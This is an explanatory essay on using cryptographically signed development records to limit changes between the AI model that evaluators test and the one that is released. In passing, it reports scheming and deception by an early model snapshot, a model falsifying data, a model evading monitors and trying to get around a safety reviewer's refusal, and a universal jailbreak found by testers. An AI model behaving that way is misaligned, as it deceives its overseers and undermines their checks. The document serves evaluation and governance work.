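# Signed audit trails for AI models, and whether they can limit changes between evaluation and release

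## What a signed record of a model's development is

A signed development record, also known as a cryptographically secure audit trail, is a chain of digitally signed entries documenting how a developer turned one version of an AI model into the next. Each entry identifies a parent version, a child version and the step between them, such as a further round of training. These records have drawn interest because external evaluators often get access to a model before its launch, the developer goes on modifying it, and customers receive a later version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a survey of ways for countries to check one another's compliance with AI treaties, suggested that a signed record could show how the two versions relate and might help to limit the change between them. Programmers have kept tamper-evident histories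 of their source code for about twenty years, and records for models would use the same few cryptographic tools.

### Models, checkpoints and systems

A language model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers called weights. They set the strength of the connections in a neural network, which passes an input through layers of processing nodes to produce an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the model's errors. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

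The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific review, divides model development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. The developer may continue training on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones (reinforcement learning). Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so a model under development keeps changing while people try to evaluate it.

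Developers often quantize a model before serving it, which means they store each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the quantized copy usually keeps the original's name, even though its arithmetic differs and it can be less accurate on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning.

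Users rarely interact with a model alone. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in use and proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the network), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's messages, therefore belongs to the system. This boundary can decide who is at fault. The paper describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a system, the AlienChat app, of producing obscene material because it found that components around the model had elicited the behaviour.

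The evaluated model is the checkpoint that outsiders test before launch, together with its settings. The released model is the checkpoint that users get, and the released system is that model plus its system prompt, filters, tools and serving software. A filter can block or rewrite the model's output, so the released system may behave quite differently from the model inside it even if the weights haven't changed.

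### Hashes and signatures

A hash function computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest, from a file of practically any length. SHA-256, one of the functions specified in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file contains a single word or a terabyte of weights.

NIST, the US standards agency, calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that has a given hash, or to find two different files that have the same hash. Any change to a file will almost certainly produce a different hash, with no visible relation to the old one. For example, the words "hello" and "Hello" differ in only one of forty bits in the usual text encoding, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

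A digital signature identifies who published a file, which a hash alone does not do. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program uses the private key and the data to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the data. In practice, the program signs the file's hash instead of the file itself because the hash is usually much smaller, as NIST noted in an early edition of its standard.

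In April 2025, Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a library for signing AI models. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for the signatures. A model usually consists of several files: the weights, a configuration, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. The format lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list.

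Hashing and signing a model takes fairly little time. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed the procedure on large open models. Hashing the files of Llama-3.1-405B, about 2,276 gigabytes in total, took some 32 minutes on a powerful server, and signing added about 0.6 seconds. Even so, the paper reports that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used the site's older signing option.

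### Chains, trees and public logs

Protecting a history requires linking its entries. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Altering entry 5 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Repairing entry 6 breaks the link to entry 7, and so on to the end. Deleting or reordering entries also breaks the links. For a log of this kind, *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) specifies that outsiders must keep copies of the log's summary hash. Otherwise, a developer who holds the only copy of the chain can rewrite an early entry and recompute everything after it, leaving no sign of the change.

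A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, arranges hashes so that one can check a single item without seeing the others. Suppose that a developer stores a model in eight files with hashes h1 to h8. The developer joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the procedure on the results until one hash is left, the root:

```
                        root
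                 /                \
           h1234                    h5678
          /     \                  /     \
       h12       h34            h56       h78
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4        h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2, and h1234 is the hash of h12 followed by h34. The root depends on every bit of all eight files.

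An inspector who already has the root receives file 3 from someone she does not trust. To check the file, she also needs the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. She hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root she already had, file 3 belongs to the model. Each of the three hashes she was given is the sibling, in the tree, of one she computed. She does not need to see the other seven files, which helps a developer that wants to keep its weights secret.

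*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification for public logs by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, calls such a list of siblings an inclusion proof. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles, so a tree with a million items needs about twenty hashes. The specification also puts different marker bytes in front of items and pairs of hashes before hashing them, which stops a cheat from passing off a pair of hashes as an item.

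For eight files, a plain list of hashes would work nearly as well. Merkle trees become worthwhile in public logs, which may hold millions of entries. The model for these logs is Certificate Transparency, which engineers created in response to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Anyone can search its logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could record any kind of binary data.

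Such a log is append-only, meaning its operator may add entries but never change or remove old ones. Auditors can test this with the same arithmetic. Suppose the bottom row of the tree represents log entries, and an auditor recorded the root, h1234, when the log had only four. The log now has eight entries, so the operator provides h5678, and the auditor checks that h1234 and h5678 combine to give the new root. If the operator had tampered with any of the first four entries, the calculation would fail.

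Sigstore, a free signing service for software, combines these steps. A developer logs in to an account to prove identity and receives a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a new key to that identity. The developer then signs the hash and submits the signature to a public log, which returns an inclusion proof to be distributed with the file. Google argues that public logging guarantees every user the same model, because a publisher cannot secretly serve a different copy to one target. That guarantee holds only if the log shows everyone the same entries. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different people, and they treat its operator as a party that must be trusted. A log can also contain false entries, which are caught only if someone notices them.

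### Attestations

The tools described so far protect files and lists, whatever they contain. An attestation adds a claim about what somebody ran, built or tested, in a statement signed by an organisation or a machine. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, uses a common format in which the statement lists the files it applies to, each with its hash. Under SLSA, a widely used framework for software, the statement also covers who built the program, with which parameters and from which components.

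A development record is a linked series of such statements. In *Attestream* (2026), a design for tracking training data and the models made from it, whoever trains a model registers an entry containing the trainer's identity, the new model's hash, pointers to the data used and to the previous model's entry, and a timestamp. Anyone can follow the pointers from a given version back to its first ancestor. A record linking an evaluated model to a released one might have just two entries, one for a last round of fine-tuning and one for quantization.

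A signed statement can still be false. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) cautions against automatically treating a signed attestation as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements. Cesarano and Monperrus note that hashing a checkpoint can confirm which file someone has but not how the developer trained it, and that relying on an attestation about the training means trusting whoever signed it. An attacker inside the training cluster could produce a poisoned model with valid signed records. Some proposals would therefore have the hardware sign the attestation from within a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor.

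### Version control for code and for models

Programmers use most of these techniques daily through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code. Git stores each piece of content under its hash. A folder is a list of names and hashes and has its own hash, so a project forms a tree much like the one above. A saved version, or commit, combines the hash of the top folder with a message, an author and the hash of the preceding commit, which makes the project's history a hash chain. thoughtram's *the anatomy of a git commit* (2014) shows that adding one space to a file changes the hash of the file, then of its folder, then of the top folder, and finally of the commit. Programmers can also sign commits.

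A growing number of papers discuss doing the same for machine learning. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, describes a shift from editable logs to records that identify data, code and weights by their hashes. These records are meant to show that the model in production corresponds to the one that passed validation.

In software, a hash shows only that something has changed, but Git also displays the changed lines, so a colleague can read them and judge whether they matter. Reviewers can't do this with a model's weights. The weights fill hundreds or thousands of gigabytes, and a round of fine-tuning may shift nearly all of them by tiny amounts, so a line-by-line comparison would consist of billions of small decimal differences. Google's engineers call models an "uninspectable collection of weights". Cesarano and Monperrus likewise distinguish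 artifacts whose behaviour one can infer by inspecting them, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour one can't infer by inspection alone.

The hashes cannot stand in for that missing reader. Two checkpoints with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical byte for byte, but different hashes show only that the files differ somewhere. A single flipped bit changes the hash as completely as a full retraining does, and even saving the same weights in another file format changes it. Cryptographers design hash functions this way because a forger could approach a target step by step if similar files had similar hashes. In the eight-file example, an inspector could at least find out which files had changed, though not by how much. Sometimes the location is misleading as well. Developers can fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called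 an adapter, and leaving the original weights alone. All eight hashes would then match even though a ninth file had altered the model's behaviour.

A developer who holds both checkpoints can measure the difference between them by subtracting one from the other, but the record exists for outsiders, who cannot do this with only the hashes.

Scher and Thiergart separate two questions such an outsider may have. The first is whether the released model is the same as the one evaluated. Hashes can settle this if they come from the files the evaluators actually tested and the files the company actually serves. The second is whether the released model is a close descendant of the evaluated one. This is harder to establish because the hashes identify only the two ends of the chain. The answer depends on the entries in between and on whether anyone but the developer can check them.

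## How models change between evaluation and release

When outside evaluators test a different version of a model from the one released, developers usually acknowledge it in a sentence or less of the system card, the safety report they publish with a new model. In April 2026, for example, the nonprofit SecureBio spent eight days testing two early checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on biology and biosecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), those checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model". OpenAI did not describe the differences in the card.

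### Early cases

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) warned in the system card that the production model's scores "may vary slightly" from the published ones because of system updates, final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. The American and British AI safety institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" before launch, but OpenAI did not say in that passage which version.

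*Scope of testing*, another passage on o1, is more precise. It lists two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. Between the two, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and formatting requests better. The company called these changes "incremental post-training improvements", noted that the base model was the same, and determined that its earlier test results still applied. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models can work on their own, said it had tested an earlier checkpoint.

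OpenAI did much the same with o3-mini in January 2025. Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and participants in two persuasion studies used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI ran its other evaluations on the launched version and said so in the system card, so readers could tell which checkpoint each result came from.

A model can also keep its name through a much larger change. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first of those tests, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize then measured 53% at the medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It used less computation than the preview, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview, but not the released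 model, on some of ARC-AGI's public examples. Nobody presented the change as minor, but anyone who chose o3 because of the December scores got a different model from the one tested.

### How long outsiders have

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects published figures on how long outsiders had access to models before launch. An AI model did the research and miclchen checked only some of it, but most entries quote the developers' or evaluators' own documents. In the table below, the entries for GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from this compilation, and the last row draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

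| Model and release | What outsiders tested | Time | What the developer said about the version or the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | METR: an earlier checkpoint | – | "Incremental post-training improvements" before release |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Red-teamers: a near-final checkpoint | – | Small further post-training on the same base model |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: one checkpoint | 7 days | The tested checkpoint was an "earlier" one |
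| o3, April 2025 | ARC Prize: a preview from December 2024 | – | The released o3 was a different model |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research: an early snapshot | – | Later training largely fixed the problems found |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute: one snapshot | Under a week | The tested snapshot was an "early" one |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research: two successive checkpoints; UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days for the UK institute | – |
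| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days | The checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research: one version | 3 days | The version was "near-final, representative" |

Outside testers used to get more time with a model before its release. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, red-teamers started in early March. By September 2024, METR had six days with o1-preview. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an exception among recent models. METR received the first checkpoint four weeks before the release and spent three weeks on the evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most such evaluations. miclchen cautions that these cases may not represent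 the industry, because many developers don't publish how long testing lasted, and that access seven days before a launch does not guarantee seven days of testing.

Short testing windows and outdated checkpoints partly share a cause. A developer that keeps training until shortly before launch can give evaluators an early checkpoint and plenty of time, or a late one and very little. The GPT-4o red-teamers had months, but they worked with snapshots "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra but had only three days to test it. It could read the model's reasoning in a high-volume test during only two of those days.

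Apollo had only three days to test Astra. The model rarely misbehaved, but it often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Given this awareness and the short time, Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK AI Security Institute also reported limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how easy the model is to monitor when it works as an agent. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

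### Versions made for testers

Some differences between the evaluated and released models are deliberate. Evaluators can learn little about how much a model knows if it refuses dangerous questions, so developers often give them a version with weaker refusals. For GPT-5.5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received a "representative launch checkpoint" and a second checkpoint with reduced refusals. SecureBio tested its GPT-5.5 checkpoints with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. For Astra, SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" checkpoint trained to refuse very little, and two configurations with safeguards.

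A helpful-only version may not be an ancestor of the released model. A developer could train it as a side branch, and a record linking the evaluated model to the released one would then need to trace both back to a common parent. The branches can also differ in ability. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict the effects of mutations in a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test involving coronaviruses and the receptors they use to enter cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better, scoring 0.45 against 0.42. All four scores were well below the levels OpenAI had set as warning signs, so the choice of version did not affect OpenAI's conclusion.

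Testing safeguards, by contrast, requires a system as close as possible to the one customers will use. In six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5, the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute to retest had a configuration error, and the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI said the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak confirmed in a separate red-teaming campaign. The weights may have been identical throughout, because the uncertainty was about the filters and settings around them.

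### Why developers change models late

The most defensible reason to change a model late is that testing found a problem, as with the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. If developers had to freeze a model when evaluation began, they would have to either release it with the faults the evaluators reported or start again.

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a model that changed between evaluation and release. In early 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed much of this to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. It trained the model further, reported that the problem was largely fixed, and released Opus 4 in May. Customers therefore received a different model from the one Apollo tested, and by Anthropic's account a considerably safer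 one. A rule forbidding all changes after evaluation would have prevented this further training.

Developers make other late changes for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI changed o1 to improve its formatting and make it follow instructions more closely. Developers also try to reduce the cost of serving a model, for instance by quantizing it or by giving it less computation per answer, as OpenAI did with o3. These changes usually come late because there is little point in optimizing a model for customers before it has finished training.

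Developers also keep adding safeguards and instructions around a finished model. OpenAI launched Astra with a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. Later that month it introduced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can handle a user's email and other accounts. In early tests, red-teamers found weaknesses in how the agents treated sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI rewrote the policy that tells the agents when to ask, then retested selected scenarios. The released system therefore differed from the one first tested, though both used Astra.

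### One name, several versions

Models also change after release, often without a new name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex kept the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month and states that the new ones "do not replace" the old. Someone using GPT-5.6 Sol that August could therefore be talking to either of two models, depending on the product.

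OpenAI ran safety and capability tests on the August versions rather than just carrying over its July results, and gave them the same risk classifications as before. The one notable setback was in simulated conversations about self-harm, where the August version of Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such increase in bad responses during online trials and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

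Shared names also make published scores harder to interpret. In the August card, OpenAI reported a score of 54.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a test based on how clinicians use AI. A month later, the Astra card listed "gpt-5.6-sol" at 60.5. The second score may belong to the July version. The amount of reasoning may also have differed, since OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest setting. A reader with only the name and the two scores can't tell why they differ.

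### Do earlier results still apply?

Developers argue that late changes are too small to invalidate earlier tests. OpenAI argued that o1's base model was the same and that the extra training affected formatting and instruction-following, not the dangerous abilities the tests measured. This is plausible for many tests of knowledge, because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training and is unlikely to learn virology from a little more training on formatting.

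In September 2026, after OpenAI revised some of the scores in its launch announcement for Astra, a company spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" (Fortune, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). (A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.) On this view, switching checkpoints changes scores about as much as rerunning the same test.

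How much a difference of a few points between the tested and released models matters depends on what the test is for. OpenAI had decided in advance that it would investigate if GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor by 30 points on a biochemistry test, and the gain was 1.35 points. The released model could have differed from the tested one by ten points without affecting the decision. In small tests, such differences can fall within the margin of error. The UK institute measured GPT-5.5's success rate on its hardest short hacking tasks at 90.5%, with a margin of error of 12.9 points.

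Other results are close to a threshold. OpenAI compares models with an expert baseline of 80% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored below the baseline when refusals were excluded, but GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel, scored 81.67%, or 49 questions, one more than the baseline. A one-question margin is weak evidence, but the change of setting was enough to move the model's score from below the baseline to above it.

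A difference of a few percentage points would matter far more for rare misbehaviour. In one of Apollo's experiments, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If the released version did so two percentage points more often, the rate would be almost thirteen times as high. OpenAI's spokesperson was talking about benchmark scores and did not claim that this kind of variation would be harmless, but a reader who applied the spokesperson's rule of thumb to Apollo's result could badly underestimate the risk.

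Critics also object that the published report describes a different model from the one in use. miclchen warns that the checkpoints given to evaluators could be "meaningfully different" from the released versions. Anthropic reported that late training had removed a serious tendency to deceive from Claude Opus 4, which supports this concern. If late training can fix dangerous behaviour, developers cannot assume that it never introduces any. They can reply that a targeted repair mostly affects the behaviour it targets, but that needs testing in each case.

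OpenAI's findings on Astra give some further support. The model became better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, especially during reinforcement learning, and this could help it evade monitors. An evaluator with a checkpoint from early in that phase could have underestimated this ability. However, the finding covers a long stretch of training and does not show that the last few days made much difference.

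The revised Astra scores also raised the question of who decides which version to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that most of the revisions favoured Astra, although two scores for Anthropic's models also rose. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Random variation should lower scores about as often as it raises them, so a pattern in one direction is suspicious, but it isn't proof, because correcting a faulty test run usually raises a score too. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the figures reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance.

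In most of these cases, outsiders have to accept the developer's judgement that the difference was small. OpenAI knew what it had changed in o1 and decided that the old results still applied. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint and could not have confirmed this without access to the later one. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio planned to check for differences by repeating its tests on the deployed model.

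### What developers disclose about versions

For o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI named the checkpoints and briefly explained the change. Its descriptions have since become less specific in some respects. For GPT-5.5, it said that CAISI, the UK institute and Apollo had each tested a "representative" checkpoint. The word suggests that the results should carry over, but OpenAI did not define it or say whether all three had tested the same checkpoint. It is also unclear how a representative checkpoint compares with SecureBio's, which differed "slightly".

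Under STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, developers should specify which version of a model they tested and which safeguards were active during testing. Readers could then distinguish a test of the bare model from a test of the product, although they would still have to trust the developer's description.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI says it is "continually iterating on our models" and takes comparison figures for older models from recent snapshots. A comparison between a new model and its predecessor may therefore use a version of the predecessor that did not exist when outsiders evaluated the predecessor. This makes sense for customers choosing between current models, but it makes changes within a single model harder to follow.

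Evaluations change as well. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test, and it also published results from slightly updated alignment tests. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer's refusal in 7.3% of runs, compared with 5% in the original version. OpenAI dated both revisions in a change log, and a development record would similarly date changes to the model.

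None of the descriptions in the table includes a hash. Publishing a hash of each tested checkpoint would at least show whether CAISI, the UK institute and Apollo tested the same files.

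## The case that a signed record can limit the changes

When a developer changes a model after evaluation, the hashes of the evaluated and released versions no longer match. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggested that if it is infeasible to stop developers from making late changes, a cryptographically secure audit trail might at least limit them. The trail would show that the released model is "a derivative of model Y with only a small number of changes", where Y is the model that outsiders evaluated.

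### The proposal and its support

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such a trail as medium and estimated that it would take one to three years to develop. They gave the same rating, with an estimate of one to four years, to using secure hardware to confirm that a company deploys exactly the model that evaluators tested. They cautioned that the various efficiency optimizations developers apply before serving a model may be hard to record in the audit trail. They were also unsure whether anyone could secure the trail well enough, since that would mean protecting the hardware, the firmware and all the software involved.

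These ratings assume the adversary is a government with large resources that wants to cheat on a treaty. A company that wants to show good faith to a regulator is an easier case.

In their survey, Scher and Thiergart cite three earlier works on audit trails. Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended audit trails for safety-critical systems in a 2020 report on how AI developers can make checkable claims. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) list verifiable audits as an unsolved problem and do not claim that a solution is feasible. Scher and Thiergart cite the third work, by Millet (2024), as an attempt to apply audit trails and version control to AI development. Their own proposal is only a few sentences and a table row, and it does not define a small change, so the details have to come from work on signing and tracking models.

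The main argument for a signed record is that current practice gives outsiders so little to check. Scher and Thiergart observe that external evaluations rely almost entirely on trust that developers are not acting adversarially. When OpenAI writes that two checkpoints "differ slightly", outsiders have no way to verify it. With a record, the developer would have to list each step, attach numbers to it and sign the list. Evaluators could then decide which tests to repeat. Unlike a freeze, a record would still allow the developer to repair a fault found in testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

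Signing also makes lying about a model riskier. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that a model's producer sign its claims about the model and that recipients decide whose claims to trust. A producer caught making a false claim loses that trust, and its signature prevents it from denying that it made the claim. The coalition adds that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that issues signing credentials. This protects well against hackers and rogue employees, but less well against a developer's own management, which may control both systems.

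### What an entry contains

Proposals for such records differ in detail, but an entry that could support a limit on change would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Parent and child | The hashes of the model before and after the step |
| Kind of step | For example, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or quantization |
| Code | The hash of the program that carried out the step, and its settings |
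| Data | A hash covering all the training examples |
| Amounts | The number of examples and updates, and the computation used |
| Environment | The hardware and software on which the step ran |
| Previous entry | The hash of the entry before this one |
| Signer | The signer's identity, the time and the signature |

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, specifies most of these fields for quantization. The entry records the hashes of the original and quantized files, the method, the tool and the tool's hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) would add the calibration data, sample text that some quantization tools use to decide which weights need the most precision. The paper also warns that a signature proves who published a quantized model but not that the signer made it faithfully from the stated original.

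The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. For a development record, this means signing at the end of each step instead of compiling the whole record on launch day.

### Following the chain

Suppose evaluators tested a model whose hash begins with 3fa9, and the company now serves one whose hash begins with 61b8. The record has four entries. The last column gives the size of each change to the weights as a percentage of the overall size of the evaluated model's weights.

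| Entry | Parent → child | Step | Examples | Updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3fa9 → c07d | Fine-tuning on formatting | 20,000 | 400 | 0.3% |
| 2 | c07d → 88e2 | Low-rank fine-tuning to fix an unsafe behaviour | 5,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 88e2 → 15bc | Quantization to 8 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 15bc → 61b8 | Conversion to the serving format | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A verifier starts with the last entry, whose child is 61b8. She checks its signature with the developer's public key and confirms that the entry appears in a public log. Its parent is 15bc, so she next looks for the entry that produced 15bc. Three entries later she reaches 3fa9, which she compares with the hash the evaluators recorded during testing. The hash chain would expose any editing or reordering of the record after it entered the log.

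Suppose she then applies a policy that allows at most five steps, all of the four kinds in the table, and at most 30,000 examples and 1,000 updates in total. The weights may change by up to 0.5% through training and 1% through quantization. The chain passes, with 25,000 examples, 500 updates, and weight changes of 0.4% through training and 0.9% through quantization.

If the developer leaves out entry 2, the verifier finds no record of what produced 88e2, so the chain is broken. If the developer adds a short round of reinforcement learning, the verifier rejects the chain however few examples it used, because that kind of step is not on the list. Another 10,000 examples of fine-tuning on formatting would exceed the limit on examples. In each case, the developer would have to go back to the evaluators before relying on their results, but the released model would not necessarily be dangerous.

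Existing tools make checks of this sort. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel system for recording how a model was made. The verifier first checks the signatures and compares each file's hash with its expected value, then checks that the recorded operations ran as expected, and finally traces the model's ancestry as far back as her policy requires. The paper also discusses in-toto, an open framework for software that lets the owner of a production process specify who may perform each step and in what order.

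A model's history can branch. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) treat it as a graph in which each version points to its parents. If evaluators tested a helpful-only side branch, the verifier would trace both the tested and the released models back to their common ancestor.

### Limits on steps and resources

The policy in the example combines three kinds of limit. For the simplest, the verifier checks that the chain has at most N steps and that every step is of a permitted kind. A developer can easily plan work to comply with such a rule, but a label like "supervised fine-tuning" covers both minor adjustments and thorough retraining.

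Limits on resources address this by restricting how much training the permitted steps may involve. If step i used eᵢ examples, tᵢ updates and cᵢ units of computation, the verifier adds up each quantity along the chain:

```
examples:      e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ  ≤  E
updates:       t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ  ≤  T
computation:   c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ  ≤  C
```

As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, the unit of text a model processes. If the 25,000 examples average 1,000 tokens each and the model has 100 billion weights, the two rounds of fine-tuning take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/670,000 of a pre-training run of 10²⁵ operations.

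The numbers also have to agree with one another. With 50 examples in each update, 25,000 examples make exactly 500 updates. If the entries had listed 5,000 updates, the developer would have gone through the data ten times or used data that it didn't record. A verifier could ask the developer which it had done, but could not catch a developer that had invented a consistent set of figures.

Limiting the number of updates sometimes also limits how far the weights can move. In plain gradient descent, each update shifts the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the needed correction. If the developer caps the gradient's length at G, one update moves the weights by at most ηG, and T updates move them by at most TηG. Developers usually train large language models with more complicated methods, which require a different formula.

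### Limits on the weights

The third kind of limit applies to the difference between the two models, whatever the developer did to produce it. Let Δ be the released weights minus the evaluated weights, and let Δⱼ be the part of Δ that belongs to weight matrix j. A policy could then set any of these limits:

```
distance:          ‖Δ‖ = √(sum of the squares of all numbers in Δ)  ≤  ε
rank:              rank(Δⱼ)  ≤  r    for every matrix j
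weights changed:   count of non-zero numbers in Δ  ≤  k
matrices touched:  count of matrices with Δⱼ ≠ 0  ≤  m
```

Distance is the easiest to interpret. Dividing it by the size of the evaluated weights, ‖W‖, gives a percentage like those in the four-entry example. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the first and last models in a chain is never more than the sum of the distances for the individual steps. The total change in the example is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.3%, and nobody has to compare the first model with the last to establish this. The true figure may be lower, because one step can partly undo another. The same inequality applies to side branches, so the distance between two branches is at most the sum of their distances from the common parent.

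The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it contains, so a large matrix of low rank can be built from far fewer numbers than it holds. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method of fine-tuning with limited computing resources, uses this property. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a developer making a rank-8 update trains one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, then multiplies them to get a full-sized change. The two small matrices hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of 16.8 million. In a model with 32 layers and four such weight matrices per layer, a rank-8 update to all of them would have about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 2.1 billion weights in the matrices themselves.

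A limit on rank restricts the form of the change but not its size. Multiplying the update by 1,000 leaves its rank at 8 and would probably wreck the model, so the rank limit should come with a limit on distance. The update has only 65,536 adjustable numbers, but adding it to the original matrix changes nearly all 16.8 million weights. A rule that counted changed weights would treat this update like a complete retraining of the matrix.

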